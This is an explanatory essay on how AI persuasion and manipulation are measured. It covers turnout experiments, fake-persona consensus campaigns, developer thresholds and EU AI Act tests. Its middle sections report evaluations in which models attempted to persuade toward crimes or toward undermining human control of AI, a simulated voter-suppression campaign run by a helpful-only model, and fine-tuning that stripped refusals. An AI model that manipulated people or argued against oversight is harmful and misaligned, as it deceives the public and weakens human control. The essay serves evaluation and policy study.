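Political scientists have a well-tested way to answer that question. In 1998, Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned 29,380 voters in New Haven to different reminders to vote, then checked public turnout records. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, although canvassers spoke to only 27 percent of the households they were assigned. The persuasion rate was 15.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for mailed cards.

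The same design would work poorly for AI texts, because so few people reply. Suppose a chatbot raises turnout from 45 to 50 percent among the 1 percent of contacted voters who talk with it. Averaged across everyone contacted, the effect is 0.05 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 15.5 million people in each group.

A campaign could spend much less by waiting until someone replies, then randomly assigning that person to a chatbot that encourages voting or one that discusses something else. Detecting the same 5-point effect would take about 1,560 people in each group, whom the campaign could find by texting roughly 312,000 voters. This would measure the effect on people who choose to talk, without paying them. It would miss any effect on people the first text annoyed, so the campaign would also need a group that received no text.

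### Effects that exist only in groups

Some influence operations try to change what people think others believe. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message to make a topic look more prominent. Identical posts are easy to spot, but an AI can reword them to look like different people's opinions.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes a more elaborate version. Five fake personas discuss a heart medication in an online forum: an expert, an anxious patient, a wellness coach, a sceptic who asks fair questions, and a former sceptic who has changed sides. Real members see what looks like a debate moving towards agreement. The report claims a 35 percent rise in searches for natural heart supplements, but it gives no comparison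 group and doesn't make clear whether the campaign ran on real platforms.

Such a campaign can succeed without a convincing argument. Hundreds of fake accounts opposed limits on chip exports to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but even if they didn't, they could have made the position look popular. Researchers could test this by showing the posts to a random half of a sample, asking everyone what share of the public opposes the limits, and comparing the answers with a real poll.

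An ordinary experiment can measure a change in one person's beliefs but can miss what happens when many people in the same group change together. Suppose 60 of 100 workers are willing to strike, but each will go ahead only if at least 50 are willing. A chatbot talks to a random half of the workforce and dissuades 15 of the willing workers. Only 45 are still willing, so the strike doesn't happen.

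strikers among workers who talked to the chatbot: 0%

strikers among workers who did not: 0%

measured effect: 0 percentage points

The chatbot ended the strike, yet the experiment finds no effect, because the workers in the control group reacted to what their colleagues did. Randomly assigning whole workplaces would reveal it, since the strike would go ahead in workplaces without the chatbot. DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison of towns has the same advantage, because it includes any votes that Fox News viewers won by talking to their neighbours. (For the same reason, dividing the whole gain by the number of viewers may overstate how many viewers the channel persuaded.)

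Researchers could also vary the share of workers who talk to the chatbot in each workplace, for example 10 percent in some, 30 percent in others and 50 percent in the rest. A sudden collapse between two of these levels would reveal a threshold. In the example above, 10 percent coverage would put off about 3 willing workers and 30 percent about 9. The strike would survive both, so researchers who stopped at 30 percent would not learn what happens at 50 percent.

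## Thresholds used by developers and regulators

A threshold is a level of measured ability or behaviour that triggers a response, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release. Thresholds are easiest to set for tasks with a checkable answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. But it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulated whole attacks, so the company concluded it had not reached the more serious level.

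Persuasion has no equivalent of a solved hacking challenge, because an argument that convinces one person may irritate the next, whereas a hacking technique that works on one copy of a program usually works on every copy. The size of the effect also depends on the topic and the comparison group, as the finance and health results for Gemini 3 Pro showed. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another, so a single score cannot cover them all.

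Comparing models with human experts doesn't settle where to set a threshold. AI models have already beaten elite debaters at changing attitudes in text conversations, but nobody knows how much harm a model that persuasive would do.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

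Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. The framework gives no number for either level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Some flexibility makes sense while the research is this young, but the alert threshold is a weak constraint if the developer can move it after a model reaches it.

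Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro as in its larger project on manipulation, where it compared the effects of manipulative conversations to those of cards, but this time with only 610 people, all in Britain. It again measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company said the results were not near the alert threshold.

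Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, that the study was too small to support much reassurance. The estimated odds that people switched sides more than doubled between the two models, but the margins of error were very wide. They say the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive. That is the best single guess, but the results are also consistent with no change.

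For a safety decision, the upper end of the margin matters more than the estimate. Suppose that 147 of 421 people (35 percent) switch sides after talking with a model, compared with 38 of 189 (20 percent) who read cards:

odds ratio = (147/274) / (38/151) ≈ 2.1, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 3.2

If the alert threshold were 3, the estimate would be below it, but the true value could easily be above it. A cautious developer would require the whole interval to fall below the threshold, which would also give it a reason to run larger studies.

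Later models have also stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, adds a warning that tests may not bring out a model's full ability and that malicious users could operate at scale. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the 3.7 results rather than a new assessment because the newer model showed no material increase in the relevant abilities. That is reasonable if the company's checks would detect a more persuasive model. General benchmarks might not detect one, since in the British 707-issue experiments extra training on persuasive replies made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one.

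### Other developers

OpenAI used to track persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated persuasion, like cybersecurity, on a scale from "low" to "critical". A single rating could hide differences between results. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* describes how GPT-4o's persuasion section combined mixed results for different kinds of output under one "medium" label.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. For persuasion, OpenAI now relies on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and looks for violations after release (summarised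 in I-COM's *OpenAI*). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company may now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

Whether persuasion meets the last criterion depends on the outcome. Most of the attitude change in the expert-persuader experiments had faded months later, so it seems reversible, but a voter who stays home on election day can't vote in that election afterwards.

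Anthropic mainly tests for misuse. When a simulated user tried to build an influence operation step by step, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added longer conversations about election integrity, and the model gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. These tests measure whether a model will help with misuse but don't measure how persuasive its help would be.

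Another Anthropic test, summarized in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, comes closer to measuring ability. A model runs a whole campaign on a simulated social media platform, where it has to deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, a version with less training to refuse harmful requests. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that Anthropic was still using this test in 2026. The test can show that a model is able to run the campaign, but not whether the campaign would stop real people from voting.

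xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports only MakeMeSay, the codeword game between models. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of games against a version of the smaller Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13 percent for the older Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at such a simple test. But the danger that xAI describes is a model with superhuman ability to manipulate what people believe, and a word game against another model is poor evidence about that.

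| Developer | Outcome measured | Who or what the model tries to influence | Threshold for persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Attitudes, behaviour and use of manipulative tactics | Paid volunteers and simulated users | Yes, exploratory |
| OpenAI | Misuse after release | Real audiences, if an operation reaches them | Dropped in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Willingness to help, and ability to run a campaign | A simulated platform | None in the tests described here |
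| xAI | Wins in a word game | Another language model | None in the system card |

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas. Developers measure different outcomes, so one developer's low risk rating isn't comparable to another's.

### When a low score means refusal

A model may do badly on a persuasion test because it can't persuade people or because it won't try. FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval measures only whether it tries. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) defines an attempt as any content apparently meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

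The test uses three models. The first is told to argue for a statement. The second plays a person who initially rates their belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. The third reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade. The test includes 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial subjects, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping for ransom. Because the target is not human, researchers can include topics that would be unethical in an experiment on people.

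*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a summary of the first results, reports that even the cautious Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in around 30 percent of the most harmful cases. GPT-4o refused on 10 to 40 percent of clearly harmful topics, depending on the type of harm. It almost never refused after the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, so its original refusals were not evidence of whether it could write such arguments.

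In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues tested newer models on the clearly harmful statements:

| Model | Share of cases with an attempt to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The instructions said that this was a research study and that the model should persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75 percent of cases. Its score therefore depends partly on the wording and heavily on a setting that users can change, so a threshold for willingness would have to specify the wording and the setting.

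These results are compatible with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's alert threshold, because Google DeepMind measured how far the model changed people's opinions, while FAR.AI measured whether it would argue for serious crimes. Outside testers had also given Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism, and Google DeepMind reports that few responses were overtly harmful. How requests are phrased may explain part of the difference. Kowal and colleagues found that leading models almost always refuse to help a user commit a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

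A test that averages over all conversations mixes willingness with ability:

average effect = share of conversations with an attempt × effect of each attempt

Suppose model A tries to persuade people in 5 percent of conversations and moves them 12 points when it does, while model B always tries but moves them only 3 points. Their average effects are 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points and 1 × 3 = 3 points, so model A looks much safer. If someone removes model A's safeguards and it tries 95 percent of the time, its average effect rises to 11.4 points.

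Developers can avoid this mistake by testing a version without safeguards, as Anthropic does for influence campaigns and xAI does for MakeMeSay. The template for safety frameworks from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly calls for state-of-the-art methods of bringing out a model's abilities. A model's willingness still matters when people can use it only through its developer's service, but its ability matters more once anyone can download it and train the refusals away.

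### The legal tests in Europe

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Its main test has four parts, and experiments are more useful for assessing some than others.

| Condition | Evidence an experiment can provide |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Transcripts, if raters agree on what counts as manipulation |
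| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Tests of how well people understood their options |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | A comparison group, which shows how many decisions changed but not whose |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Usually none, because researchers design the study to avoid harm |

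A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires actual or reasonably likely significant harm.

The last condition creates a mismatch. An ethical experiment on investment uses fictitious funds or small bonuses, so even a model that changes everyone's decision does no significant harm. But the words "reasonably likely" mean that regulators don't have to wait for victims, and they can combine an experimental result with other evidence. Suppose an experiment shows that a chatbot raises the share of people who choose a high-fee fund by 15 percentage points. If 10,000 savers use it and the fund costs each investor £400 more than the alternative, then

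expected loss = 10,000 × 0.15 × £400 = £600,000

The experiment supplies only the 15 points. The regulator also needs separate evidence on fees and users, and a reason to think people would be as easy to steer when their own savings are at stake. It then has to decide whether £400 is significant harm to one person, or whether £600,000 is significant harm to a group. Google DeepMind's critical level has a similar gap, since it requires severe harm but the company's experiments measure changes in belief and behaviour.

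The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A change in belief can therefore count even if nobody has yet made a harmful decision, so the Code is closer to what persuasion experiments measure.

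Signatories to the Code have to define measurable levels of risk. OpenAI is a signatory, so it has agreed to assess manipulation risk for the EU, although its own 2025 framework does not track that risk. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code, as quoted by METR, defines as going beyond best practice. This standard is vague for manipulation because developers have not yet agreed on what to measure.

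### Thresholds for trust, morale and deterrence

None of the developers' tests described above measures whether a model makes people distrust an accurate source, give up on a shared effort or hold back out of fear. A threshold based on attitudes could miss all three effects.

A threshold would make developers look for such effects before release. Monitoring can start only after release, and it doesn't work for models that people download and run on their own computers. It is also aimed at users who break the rules, so it might miss an assistant that made millions of users slightly more suspicious of accurate news if no malicious account was involved.

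The case for monitoring is that the same ability can help or harm, depending on who uses it and why. A reporter who exposes a corrupt police force lowers trust in it, and a friend who talks someone out of a hopeless lawsuit weakens their will to continue. A threshold on the ability to cause either effect would restrict good advice along with sabotage. Investigators who see hundreds of fake accounts posing as striking workers have much better evidence of harm than a laboratory score provides. Anthropic (2026) takes this approach in its September threat report, which lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse to detect and disrupt.

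Deterrence seems best suited to monitoring, because a threat's effect depends heavily on whether the target thinks the sender can carry it out. A threshold for trust might work if it were based on whether a model made people's estimates of a source's error rate less accurate, because a model that lowered trust by fairly reporting real errors would then pass.

Morale is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can count hours of work or sessions attended. A developer could begin with an alert threshold that triggers further tests rather than restrictions. If a model told to discourage volunteers reduced attendance much more than a skilled person given the same instructions, the developer would test it for longer and on other tasks. The developer could also watch for attempts to use the model to discourage strikers, campaigners or soldiers.
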